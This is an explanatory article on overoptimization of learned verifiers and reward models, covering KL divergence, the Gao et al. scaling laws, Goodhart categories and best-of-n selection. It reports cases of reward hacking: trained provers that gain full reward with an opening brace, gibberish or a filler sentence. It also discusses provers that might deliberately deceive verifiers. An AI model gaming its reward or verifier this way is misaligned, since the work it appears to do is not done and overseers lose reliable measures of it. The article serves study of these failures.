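# Exploitation of learned verifiers as reward-model overoptimization

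## What is a learned verifier, and what does it mean to overoptimize one?

A learned verifier is a model, usually a language model, trained on examples to predict whether an answer, or a single step of the reasoning behind it, is correct. Developers use verifiers to choose among answers from another model and to reward that model during training. Both uses favour answers that score well, even though some of them may be wrong. If the selection or training goes far enough, the verifier's score can keep rising while the share of correct answers levels off or falls. Researchers call this overoptimization.

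Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recorded a clear case of overoptimization in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics problems and rewarded every answer that a two-part checker accepted. A program first compared the answer with the known solution by fixed rules. If it found no match, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, which the researchers had fine-tuned for the task, judged the answer. At each checkpoint they also sampled answers to 1,000 training problems and had GPT-4o, a much stronger model, grade them. The reward and GPT-4o's grades stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the reward jumped but the grades did not, and towards the end of the run the grades fell steeply. The model in training had begun to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long runs of gibberish, and the small verifier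 accepted both.

The verifier's earlier test results gave no sign of this divergence. On a fixed set of answers that the program had failed to match, fine-tuning had raised the verifier's precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of right answers that it accepts) from 0.49 to 0.62. The same small model without fine-tuning produced no such divergence in the same role.

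### How verifiers learn, and how they arrive at a score

The prover, also called the generator or the policy, is the model whose answers a verifier judges. An outcome verifier gives one score to a whole answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes a verifier that reads a school mathematics problem and a candidate solution, and outputs the probability that the solution is correct. It is trained on solutions that the prover wrote, each labeled correct or incorrect based only on whether the final answer matches the known one. For programming tasks, *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) labels a program correct if it passes all the test cases. The verifiers in Huang's experiments should have an easier task, because they also receive the reference answer and only need to decide whether the prover's answer agrees with it.

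Because its training examples come from one prover at one time, an outcome verifier learns to recognise that prover's typical mistakes. The prover's answers may later move away from those the verifier saw in training, a change called drift. The verifier's test accuracy on the old answers is then a poor guide to how well it scores the new ones.

A process verifier scores each step of a solution. To train one, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, which yielded about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To rank whole solutions, they multiplied the step probabilities into a single score, so ten steps at 0.95 each come to about 0.60. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, examined two families of process verifiers that follow other conventions. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM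 estimates the chance of eventual success at each step, so the last step's score is used for the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is meant to locate the first error, so the lowest step score is used, and the same ten steps would come to 0.95. When step scores are multiplied, every uncertain step lowers the total. Under the lowest-step rule, a solution that claims almost nothing runs little risk of a low score.

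### Optimizing against a verifier

The simplest way to use a verifier is best-of-n selection, which samples n answers from the prover, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The prover's weights don't change, so the method can only return an answer that the prover would sometimes have written anyway.

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the prover's weights. In each round the prover writes answers, the verifier scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The next round starts from the updated prover, so an answer that was very rare at first can become the usual one after hundreds of rounds, as the opening brace did. This can happen without the prover planning it, because the update reinforces whatever scored well, regardless of why.

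To say how far either method has gone, researchers often use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the optimized prover π and the original prover π₀. For each answer y that the optimized prover writes, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its old probability, and then averages:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over y from π of log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

With natural logarithms, the distance is measured in nats. It is zero for an unchanged prover. If a prover now writes only answers that used to make up one percent of its output, in the same relative proportions as before, the distance is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

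For best-of-n selection the value follows from n alone. Rank all the answers that the original prover might give by their score, and let u be the fraction that scores below a given answer. A single draw falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal density. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*:

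KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of ten samples gives a divergence of about 1.4 nats, the best of a hundred gives 3.6, and the best of a thousand gives 5.9. These figures assume that no two answers tie. A verifier that outputs only yes or no produces ties constantly, and the divergence then can't exceed log(1/p), where p is the share of answers it accepts, because selection can only discard the rejected answers. RL has no such formula, so experimenters track the divergence during training.

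### Proxy reward, gold reward and blind spots

Goodhart's law is the adage that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and his co-authors distinguish the proxy reward, the score that optimization raises, from the gold reward, the standard the proxy stands in for. For a learned verifier, the proxy reward is its score and the gold reward is actual correctness.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, put this correspondence into symbols for a verifier that accepts or rejects. Let R be 1 for an accepted answer and c be 1 for a correct one, and 0 otherwise. The average of R over the prover's answers is the acceptance rate, which is the proxy reward, and the average of c is the success rate, which is the gold reward. An answer with R = 1 and c = 0 lies in a blind spot of the verifier, and they call it an accepted error, or a hack. The proxy–gold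 gap is the proxy reward minus the gold reward. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the gap equals the share of the prover's answers that fall into blind spots. Otherwise, it equals the share wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected, so the two kinds of error can cancel out. A verifier that wrongly accepts ten answers in a hundred and wrongly rejects ten others has a gap of zero, but an optimizer can still find the wrongly accepted answers.

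Verifiers have different kinds of blind spots. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a prover failed the problem it had been given and then appended a different, already solved problem. The reward model scored the whole response and gave it 1.0. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a prover against the Qwen process verifier, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to 0%. The prover's entire output had become "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A verifier that searches for the first error finds none in that sentence.

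A verifier's score can rise while the success rate falls. Suppose a verifier accepts 50% of answers and a tenth of those are wrong, so 45% of all answers are both correct and accepted. Training then raises acceptance to 80%, but half of the accepted answers are now wrong. The reward rises by 30 points, but only 40% of all answers are now correct and accepted. Moya and colleagues give the general condition for a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. If p is the acceptance rate and q is the wrong share of accepted answers, correctness falls whenever p·(dq/dt) > (1 − q)·(dp/dt), meaning that the loss from a growing wrong share outweighs the gain from higher acceptance.

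The same paper reports simulated training runs on a small artificial problem, starting from different values of q. At 0.1, correctness and reward rose together for the whole run. At 0.3, correctness rose at first and then declined. At 0.5, it declined from the beginning. The run starting at 0.3 is a textbook case of overoptimization, which begins when correctness peaks. When it begins therefore depends on both the verifier and how many blind-spot answers the prover writes at the start of training.

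They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was correct only in those two digits. After 20 rounds of RL, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. The run shows how RL can teach a model to exploit a verifier's blind spot. It doesn't show how often learned verifiers have blind spots that large, because the researchers planted this one and included examples of exploiting it in the model's initial training.

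A wide gap between reward and accuracy is not by itself overoptimization. In the other run by Tiwari and colleagues, against the smaller Skywork verifier, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 on hard competition problems, while accuracy never exceeded 3 or 4%. The reward became worthless as a measure of progress, but the prover could hardly solve these problems to begin with, so there was almost no accuracy to lose.

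### How verifiers differ from preference reward models

Overoptimization was first measured carefully in preference reward models, which differ from verifiers in that they predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Estimating human preferences precisely takes a great many labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth and trained smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. Adding the same constant to all of a reward model's scores leaves its predicted preferences unchanged, so they shifted each model's scores to make the original prover average zero. They also scaled the gold scores by their spread. Their curves show how one model's scores depart from another's, and it is an assumption that the results extend to human judgment.

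An answer is usually either correct or incorrect, so the gold reward for a verifier is a success rate. It has a fixed meaning and ranges from zero to one. A prover that answers every problem with an opening brace scores zero and cannot do worse. Under the laws that Gao et al. fitted to preference models, gold reward falls without limit as optimization continues, so those laws cannot apply unchanged to success rates, at least not far past the peak.

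The second advantage is that correctness can often be checked. Mathematics problems have answer keys and programs have tests, so researchers can compare the verifier's score with the real success rate throughout training. These checks also make errors. The rule-based programs that Huang and colleagues tested were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers, mostly for unfamiliar formatting. The team therefore used GPT-4o as its reference, after confirming on 1,000 examples that it agreed closely with human graders.

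A learned verifier is most useful where no program can do the checking, for instance on a new question without an answer key or on a written argument. But the gap between a verifier's scores and actual correctness can be measured only where checking is easy, which is where a verifier is needed least. Applying those measurements elsewhere takes a further argument.

Verifiers also make errors before anyone optimizes against them. Some are more prone to accept wrong answers, others to reject right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, cites a language-model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on 500 mathematics problems. It also cites a mathematics reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers, which were synthetic corruptions, and rejected 39.2% of right ones. If a prover were right half the time, AceMath-7B-RM would accept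 about 31% of its answers, so the proxy–gold gap would start out negative. The gap's initial sign doesn't predict which errors an optimizer will later find.

### A right answer and sound reasoning

"Correct" can mean that the final answer is right or that the reasoning behind it is sound. A solution may add where it should multiply, make another mistake two lines later, and still reach the right number. A grader using only an answer key would mark it correct, but a teacher who read the reasoning would not.

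An outcome verifier learns from final answers, so that solution is labeled "correct" in its training data. Cobbe et al. and Lightman et al. both note that some of their training solutions are of this kind. A verifier that accepts such solutions is correct about the final answers, but it has learned from its training labels to accept unsound reasoning, even before any optimization against it begins.

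The mislabelled solutions seem to make verifiers worse even when they are judged only on final answers. Lightman's team trained small outcome verifiers on identical sets of solutions, labelled either by the answer key or by a large process verifier, which would often catch bad reasoning behind a right answer. The verifiers trained on the process verifier's labels were noticeably better at picking solutions with the right final answer. The team cautions that its dataset probably exaggerates the problem, because right answers reached by bad reasoning are unusually common in it.

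Measuring soundness itself is much harder. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures it on a narrow task. A model is given a request and a set of access rules, says whether the rules allow or block the request, and cites the features of the request that decided the matter. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out every minimal set of features that suffices for each decision and score the cited reasons exactly, from 0 for irrelevant to 1 for faithful. Given pairs of explanations that differed in faithfulness, a verifier that looked only at the decision scored the worse one higher 50.4% of the time, with ties counted as half. That is about chance, so even before any training, this verifier's scores carry no information about the reasons.

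Training a 4-billion-parameter model on that decision-only reward moved its faithfulness from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the noise. Nearly every explanation already gave the right decision, so the reward reached its maximum almost at once, and 137 of the 150 training steps provided no signal. The same model reached 0.871, averaged over two runs, when trained on the exact faithfulness score.

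Another imperfect reward did cause damage. It checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision but didn't penalize superfluous ones, so the model learned to cite around eight features where three might have decided the case. The proxy reward ended at 0.940, while faithfulness fell to 0.667. The final gap of 0.27 was close to the 0.29 under the decision-only reward, but nearly all of the decision-only gap was there from the start, whereas the padding came from training. These verifiers are formulas written by hand for a single kind of task. When the team repeated the experiment with other models and settings, the damage went in the same direction in all ten repetitions, but its size did not hold up.

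## How does true quality change as a proxy reward is optimized harder?

Most of the runs described so far include proxy and gold reward measurements at only a few points. Locating the onset of overoptimization requires measuring the gold reward throughout optimization, and learning what moves the onset requires doing this for many proxies. Gao and colleagues made these measurements for preference reward models. As the prover's KL divergence from its starting point grew, the gold reward first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of that divergence, then levelled off, peaked and fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. They fitted the curves with two short formulas, one for best-of-n selection and one for RL, each with two coefficients that together determine the onset.

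### A reward model in place of human judges

They studied the kind of training that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows written instructions. Human judges would have had to rate fresh responses at every level of optimization, for many proxy sizes and amounts of data, and rate enough of them to distinguish neighbouring points on a curve. Instead of human judges, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, called the gold model, which could score any response cheaply.

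A prover with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts. The gold model scored both responses, and the higher-scoring one was labeled as preferred, however small the difference. The team trained the proxies on 90,000 of these comparisons and held out another 10,000 to test them. They dropped two further proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than guessing. Then they optimized the prover against each remaining proxy and recorded the average score of its responses under both the proxy and the gold model. For RL, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO) without a penalty on KL divergence. A gold reward of 1 means that the average response is one standard deviation better than the original prover's.

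One large batch of N samples is enough to estimate the average gold reward of best-of-n selection for every n smaller than N. OpenAI's blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains the method, which ranks the samples by proxy score from worst to best. The sample in position i wins in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible groups of n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate is the average gold score, with each sample weighted by its share of wins. It is much less noisy than an estimate from repeatedly drawing n samples.

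### The two laws

The laws use d, the square root of the KL divergence, because the divergence behaves like a squared distance. This scale is natural because, with a perfect proxy and normally distributed gold scores, the average gold score of the best answer rises almost linearly with d. The best of 10 answers lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 lies 2.51 above, and the best of 1,000 lies 3.24 above. The corresponding values of d are 1.18, 1.90 and 2.43, so the gain per unit of d is 1.30, 1.32 and 1.33.

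No other way of choosing answers could do much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a ceiling for normally distributed gold scores with standard deviation σ. They start from an inequality that holds for every positive number t:

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, so the gain is at most σ√(2·KL), or about 1.41 standard deviations per unit of d.

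A real proxy falls short of that line, and Gao and colleagues found that these formulas describe the gold reward it delivers:

best-of-n: gold = d(α − βd)

RL: gold = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the early gain, and β sets how fast the losses build up. Both depend on the proxy, and β shrinks as the proxy gets larger. They also depend on the optimization method. RL needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same gain, so α and β cannot be compared between the two methods.

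The onset is the point where the slope of the curve reaches zero. For best-of-n selection the gold reward is αd − βd², its slope is α − 2βd, and the onset is therefore

d = α/(2β)

The gold reward reaches its maximum of α²/(4β) at d = α/(2β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives this distance as the maximum gold score.) The gold reward falls back to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the maximum.

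For RL the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The onset is

d = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gold reward there is β·exp(α/β − 1). It returns to its starting level when d is e times the onset distance, e being about 2.72.

The coefficient β matters much more under the RL law than under the best-of-n law. For best-of-n selection, halving β doubles the onset distance, quadruples the KL divergence at the onset and doubles the peak gold reward. For RL, halving β moves the onset from a distance of d to e·d². With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the RL onset comes at d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats. With β = 0.25 it comes at d = 20, or about 400 nats, which is too far out to trust the formula. Even a 10% error in β, such as 0.45 instead of 0.5, moves the onset from 7.4 to 11.5 nats. An RL onset extrapolated from early data is therefore a rough guess unless the fit is very tight.

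### A worked example

For best-of-n selection, the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n converts the KL at onset into a number of samples. The table below covers n from 10 to 60,000. Its last column applies the best-of-n law with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
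| 400 | 5.0 | 2.23 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Overoptimization begins at d = 1/(2 × 0.2) = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats, or n of about 1,400. Gold reward peaks there at 2.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 2.5) = 1.25.

Most of the benefit comes early. Going from 1 sample to 10 raises the gold reward by 0.90, while going from 100 to 1,400 raises it by only 0.07. The decline past the peak is slow, and the best of 60,000 samples is about as good as the best of 100. Under this law, the gold reward falls back to zero at d = 5, a KL divergence of 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion samples per question. Because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, best-of-n selection would exhaust its sampling budget long before doing that much damage.

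RL can move a policy further from its starting point than is practical with best-of-n selection. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization, RL could typically reach a KL divergence of around 10 nats from the initial policy before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n selection would need n of about 60,000 to reach the same divergence.

### How far the laws hold

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the gold reward followed the formula. This was a real test because they could not have chosen the curve's shape to fit the new data.

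The RL law has weaker support. The team chose it after trying several formulas on their curves, then checked that a fit to the early part of a curve extended to the later part. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably wrong near the start of training. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes that problem, but the new formula extrapolated much worse. They also tried a power of d in place of the logarithm. The best-fitting exponents were small, and a power with a very small exponent behaves almost like a logarithm, so they kept the simpler form. They mention visually similar results on another task, question answering with the web-browsing system WebGPT, but give no details.

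They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. A linear function of d looked roughly right but did not fit well, because the best-of-n proxy scores curve slightly. Fits to the early data also underestimated later proxy scores. So the laws predict the gold reward, but the gap between proxy and gold is much less predictable because it also depends on the proxy score.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 samples, which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples it picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. A developer looking at a handful of prompts could easily miss the peak in the average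 curve or see one that isn't there.

The horizontal axis can also overstate the KL divergence of best-of-n selection. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper limit on this divergence. The formula can be too high when scores tie, as they do with verifiers that output only yes or no, but also when every answer has its own score. Suppose the prover gives one of two answers, each half the time, and the proxy prefers the second. As n grows, best-of-n almost always selects the second answer, and the divergence approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

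They show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the prover's most likely answer. A solution of several hundred words can be worded in so many ways that δ is usually tiny and the formula is accurate. For an answer as short as "A sponge", the formula may overstate the divergence substantially. This error does not change the gold reward at a given n, but it shifts the point along the d axis, so a best-of-n curve for short answers may not be directly comparable with an RL curve.

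### Noise can slow the gain

The gold reward may fall for several reasons. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the ways that optimizing a measure can go wrong into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues used these categories to interpret their coefficients.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is usually not the best player.

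In the simplest model, the proxy score is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z. Suppose both follow normal distributions with mean zero. The expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score s is then

E[X | X + Z = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When X and Z are normal, the best prediction of X from X + Z is a linear function of the sum. Its slope is the covariance of X with the sum, divided by the variance of the sum. Because Z is independent of X, that covariance is Var(X).

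If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, half of any increase in the proxy score is an increase in gold reward, and if the noise has three times the variance, a quarter is. However small this fraction gets, it stays positive, so the gold reward should keep rising as long as the proxy score does. In the experiments, the gold reward fell while the proxy score was still rising, so independent normal noise can't be the whole explanation.

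Letting the noise depend on the gold reward does not help, provided that the two remain jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out this case. Let a be the variance of the gold reward, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. When one selects for proxy scores above a high threshold m, the expected gold reward grows like

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

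They show that if the gold reward varies more than the error, this fraction is positive and stronger selection keeps raising the gold reward. If the error varies more and is strongly negatively correlated with the gold reward, a + c can be negative, in which case the gold reward falls from the start. The gold reward does not rise and then fall in either case.

The effect of harder selection depends on the shape of the error distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, where extreme values are exponentially rare, with heavy-tailed errors, where they are much more common. When the error is independent of the gold reward and its tails are light enough, harder selection raises the gold reward without limit, provided the gold reward has no upper bound. When the error is heavy-tailed and the gold reward has a sufficiently lighter tail,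 harder selection eventually returns the expected gold reward to its starting value, because a very high score almost always comes from one enormous error unrelated to the answer's quality. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier blog post on the same model, describes how mild selection helps in the heavy-tailed case and stronger selection gradually cancels the benefit.

Independent noise can produce a peak in the gold reward if it is heavy-tailed, but it cannot push the gold reward below its starting level. For any fixed noise value z, selecting answers that score above m means selecting those whose gold reward is above m − z, and their average gold reward is never lower than the average over all answers. Under the fitted laws, however, the gold reward keeps falling past its starting level.

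Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see whether their errors are heavy-tailed. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. The researchers then used an optimization method to search for text with extreme scores under the larger model. The best sequence they found scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model would almost never have written it. They conclude that the tails are probably light, but warn that the errors are unlikely to be independent of quality.

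Many verifiers output a probability, which can't exceed 1, so their errors can't be heavy-tailed. But the small verifier that Huang and colleagues used ended up rewarding a single opening brace, so something other than heavy-tailed errors must be able to cause overoptimization.

### Answers outside the familiar range

Gao and colleagues think that most of the decline is extremal Goodhart, in which the prover's answers drift into a region where the relation between proxy score and quality weakens or reverses. Their example is answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that length is good without limit, and an optimized prover will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping. *Embedded Agency* compares this with the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal effects are harder to anticipate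 because the behaviour can change sharply as optimization increases.

An invented example shows how a small blind spot can produce a peak in true quality. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 answers from a prover are ordinary. On these, the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise of the same variance, so the variance-ratio formula applies and half of any increase in the score is real. The other answer is gibberish. Its gold reward is three standard deviations below average, but the proxy scores it above every ordinary answer. If the proxy picks the best of n = 10 samples, they include gibberish only 1% of the time, and the selected answer averages 1.05 standard deviations better than an unselected one. With n = 100, gibberish appears 9.5% of the time, but the average gain rises to 1.32. With n = 1,000, it appears 63% of the time, and the selected answer averages 1.05 standard deviations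 worse than an unselected one.

A test on 100 random answers would most likely contain no gibberish, so the proxy would look fine. The decline in this example is much steeper than in the measured curves. A gradual decline would require many blind spots of different sizes, or a proxy whose errors grow gradually as answers become less familiar.

For a verifier, the gold reward is either 1 or 0. If, among all the answers the prover might give to a problem, the share that are correct never falls as the verifier's score rises, then increasing n in best-of-n selection can't reduce the success rate, no matter how noisy the verifier is. The success rate can decline only if answers in some range of high scores are less often correct than answers in some lower range. Ordinary accuracy measures can miss this because they average over all answers, and very few answers may fall in the top range.

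Some theory now covers errors that depend on quality in this way. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that independent errors can make the proxy and the goal negatively correlated among the top scores, if the errors have a thicker tail than the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption and study a case in which the error tends to be largest where the gold reward is smallest. In their example, the gold reward averages 1 before selection and can't go below zero. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores drives it towards zero, which independent noise could never do. Surprisingly, the decline is faster when the error has a lighter tail. They chose their pair of distributions because it can be solved, so the example proves that such a collapse is possible but doesn't show that real verifiers behave this way.

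Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy rewards features that correlate with quality but don't cause it. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so length correlates with quality in the training data, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. A prover that adds length therefore raises its proxy score without raising the gold reward. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to look like regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

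They connect the categories to their laws by treating the proxy score as growing roughly in a straight line with d, so that the difference between the slope of that line and α measures the regressional loss. In their account, the β term measures mostly the extremal loss, which they calculate is the only part that repeated retraining of the proxy would reduce. This reading is plausible and fits the finding that larger proxies have a smaller β, as one would expect if they are more robust to unfamiliar answers. But no experiment in the paper removes one kind of error while keeping the others, and the straight line fit the proxy score poorly. The division into α losses and β losses is therefore better treated as an interpretation than as a measurement.

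### A ceiling instead of a peak

Aouad and colleagues repeated the set-up on a larger scale in 2026. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested best-of-n selection on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples, or about 8 nats.

Their theory adds a second limit to the σ√(2·KL) ceiling. Imagine a large pool of possible answers with independent, normally distributed gold rewards. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, and says nothing about the others. If a fraction p of the pool is relevant to any given prompt, the best an optimizer can do is find the best of about 2pM answers. Combining the two limits gives

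gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

In this model, the gain can rise with the square root of the KL divergence, as in the early part of the measured curves, until the divergence is about log(pM). More optimization can't help past that point. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the gold reward could stay level or fall.

The model also leaves out the suspected main cause of the fall in gold reward. Because the gold rewards of different answers are independent, comparing two answers gives no information about a third, similar answer. A real proxy generalizes from the answers it has seen to similar ones, and extremal Goodhart occurs when it generalizes wrongly. An optimizer that chooses an answer outside the comparisons gets an average answer in the model, but may get gibberish in practice.

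In the experiments, the peak gold reward grew with the amount of data much as the theory predicts, even though the gold scores for the four prompts examined were not quite normally distributed. The experiments did not include a new fit of the α and β formulas. The paper also cites a 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues, which found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Together, these results provide independent support for the general shape of the curve and the square root at its start. The evidence for the exact form of the decline, and so for the onset formulas, still comes mainly from the 2022 experiments.

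### Manipulation and mistaken labels

The remaining category, adversarial Goodhart, covers provers that actively manipulate the proxy, for example by working out what it rewards and writing answers to deceive it. Gao and colleagues say that the models in their experiments, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, weren't capable enough to do this. They consider it quite plausible that later systems will be, and warn that the laws may then break down. An adversarial prover could go straight to a blind spot instead of finding one by chance through sampling, so curves fitted to weaker provers might poorly predict the KL divergence at which the gold reward starts to fall.

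They also left out errors in the labels, since the gold model's choice counts as right by definition. Human labellers make mistakes, and sometimes prefer a response that only appears to do what they want. The paper mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The riddle about holes shows the same problem in the gold model, which scored the pothole answer (0.55) above the correct answer, a sponge (0.48). Someone who knew the answer would have seen that selection made things worse, but the gold curve counted it as an improvement.

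Similarly, if a verifier is trained on an answer key and the gold reward uses the same key, the gold reward will not fall when optimization favours right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

Finally, the gold model and all the proxies are GPT-3-style models, and the team notes that reward models tend to be substantially correlated. If the proxies share some of the gold model's mistakes, the gap between their scores and the gold model's won't reveal them. Proxies trained on human labels might therefore depart from human judgment sooner than these curves suggest, but the experiment can't measure how much sooner.

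## What happens when a verifier picks the best of many answers?

A year before Gao and colleagues published their laws, Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar reversal with a 6-billion-parameter verifier on school mathematics problems. The solutions it ranked highest were correct more often as the number of candidates grew to 400, and less often beyond that. Some later experiments reproduced the fall, while in others the success rate levelled off or kept rising. The outcome depends on how often the highest-scoring answers are correct, and on whether there are enough candidates for those answers to appear.

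### The turn at 400 solutions

The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The team set aside 1,000 for testing and fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the rest for two epochs, or passes through the data. They stopped that early because a verifier can only find a correct solution if the model has written one, and further training made the model's solutions too alike. With more training, the model's accuracy with one guess per problem kept improving, but its chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped.

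This prover then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in all, and the team labeled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer. They trained a separate verifier of the same size on the labeled solutions for one epoch. At test time the prover wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score. Together, the two 6-billion-parameter models did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model answering alone.

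When the team gave the 6-billion-parameter verifier more solutions to rank, results improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then declined. They inferred that "the risk of finding adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefit of a wider search. The solutions all came from ordinary sampling, so "adversarial" does not imply that the prover meant to fool the verifier. In their other experiments they used 100 solutions per problem, which gave most of the benefit with modest computation.

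### A blind spot of one in a thousand

The earlier example of gibberish in one answer out of 1,000 showed that a very rare kind of error is enough to produce such a turn. For a verifier, suppose again that one sample in 1,000 is a wrong answer that outscores every correct one. The chance that n samples include no such answer is 0.999ⁿ, so best-of-n returns one with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Suppose also that the verifier makes no other mistakes, and let p be the share of the prover's answers that are correct. Then

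success rate = 0.999ⁿ − (0.999 − p)ⁿ

The second term removes the cases in which every sample is an ordinary wrong answer. The table applies the formula to an easy problem, which the prover solves 30% of the time, and a hard one, which it solves 1% of the time.

| n | Chance of returning the blind-spot answer | Success, easy problem | Success, hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 30% | 1% |
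| 10 | 1% | 96% | 9% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% | 57% |
| 400 | 33% | 67% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% | 37% |

Success on the easy problem peaks at about 16 samples. Success on the hard problem peaks at about 240, because the search needs many samples to find a correct answer at all. When p and the blind-spot share b are both small, the peak lies near

n = ln(1 + p/b) / p

Making the blind spot ten times rarer only moves the peak in success on the hard problem from about 240 samples to about 460, but it raises the success rate at the peak from 72% to 95%.

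The example exaggerates the loss by giving every problem the same blind spot. With that assumption, selection would return a wrong answer 96% of the time at n = 3,200. If only one problem in twenty had a blind spot, the loss could never exceed five percentage points. A mistake that occurred once in every 1,000 samples on all problems would also have appeared about 750 times in the verifier's training data, labeled as wrong, so the verifier would have had a good chance to learn it. The mistakes it still misses after training are probably rarer, or specific to certain problems.

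Cobbe and colleagues found that voting partly solves this problem. Instead of returning the top-ranked solution, they took a vote among the final answers of the highest-ranked solutions. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 solutions, and among roughly the top 30 of 3,200. The blind-spot example suggests why this helps. About three of the 3,200 samples would be blind-spot answers, and they cannot outvote the other 27 in the top 30 if most of those agree on the right number.

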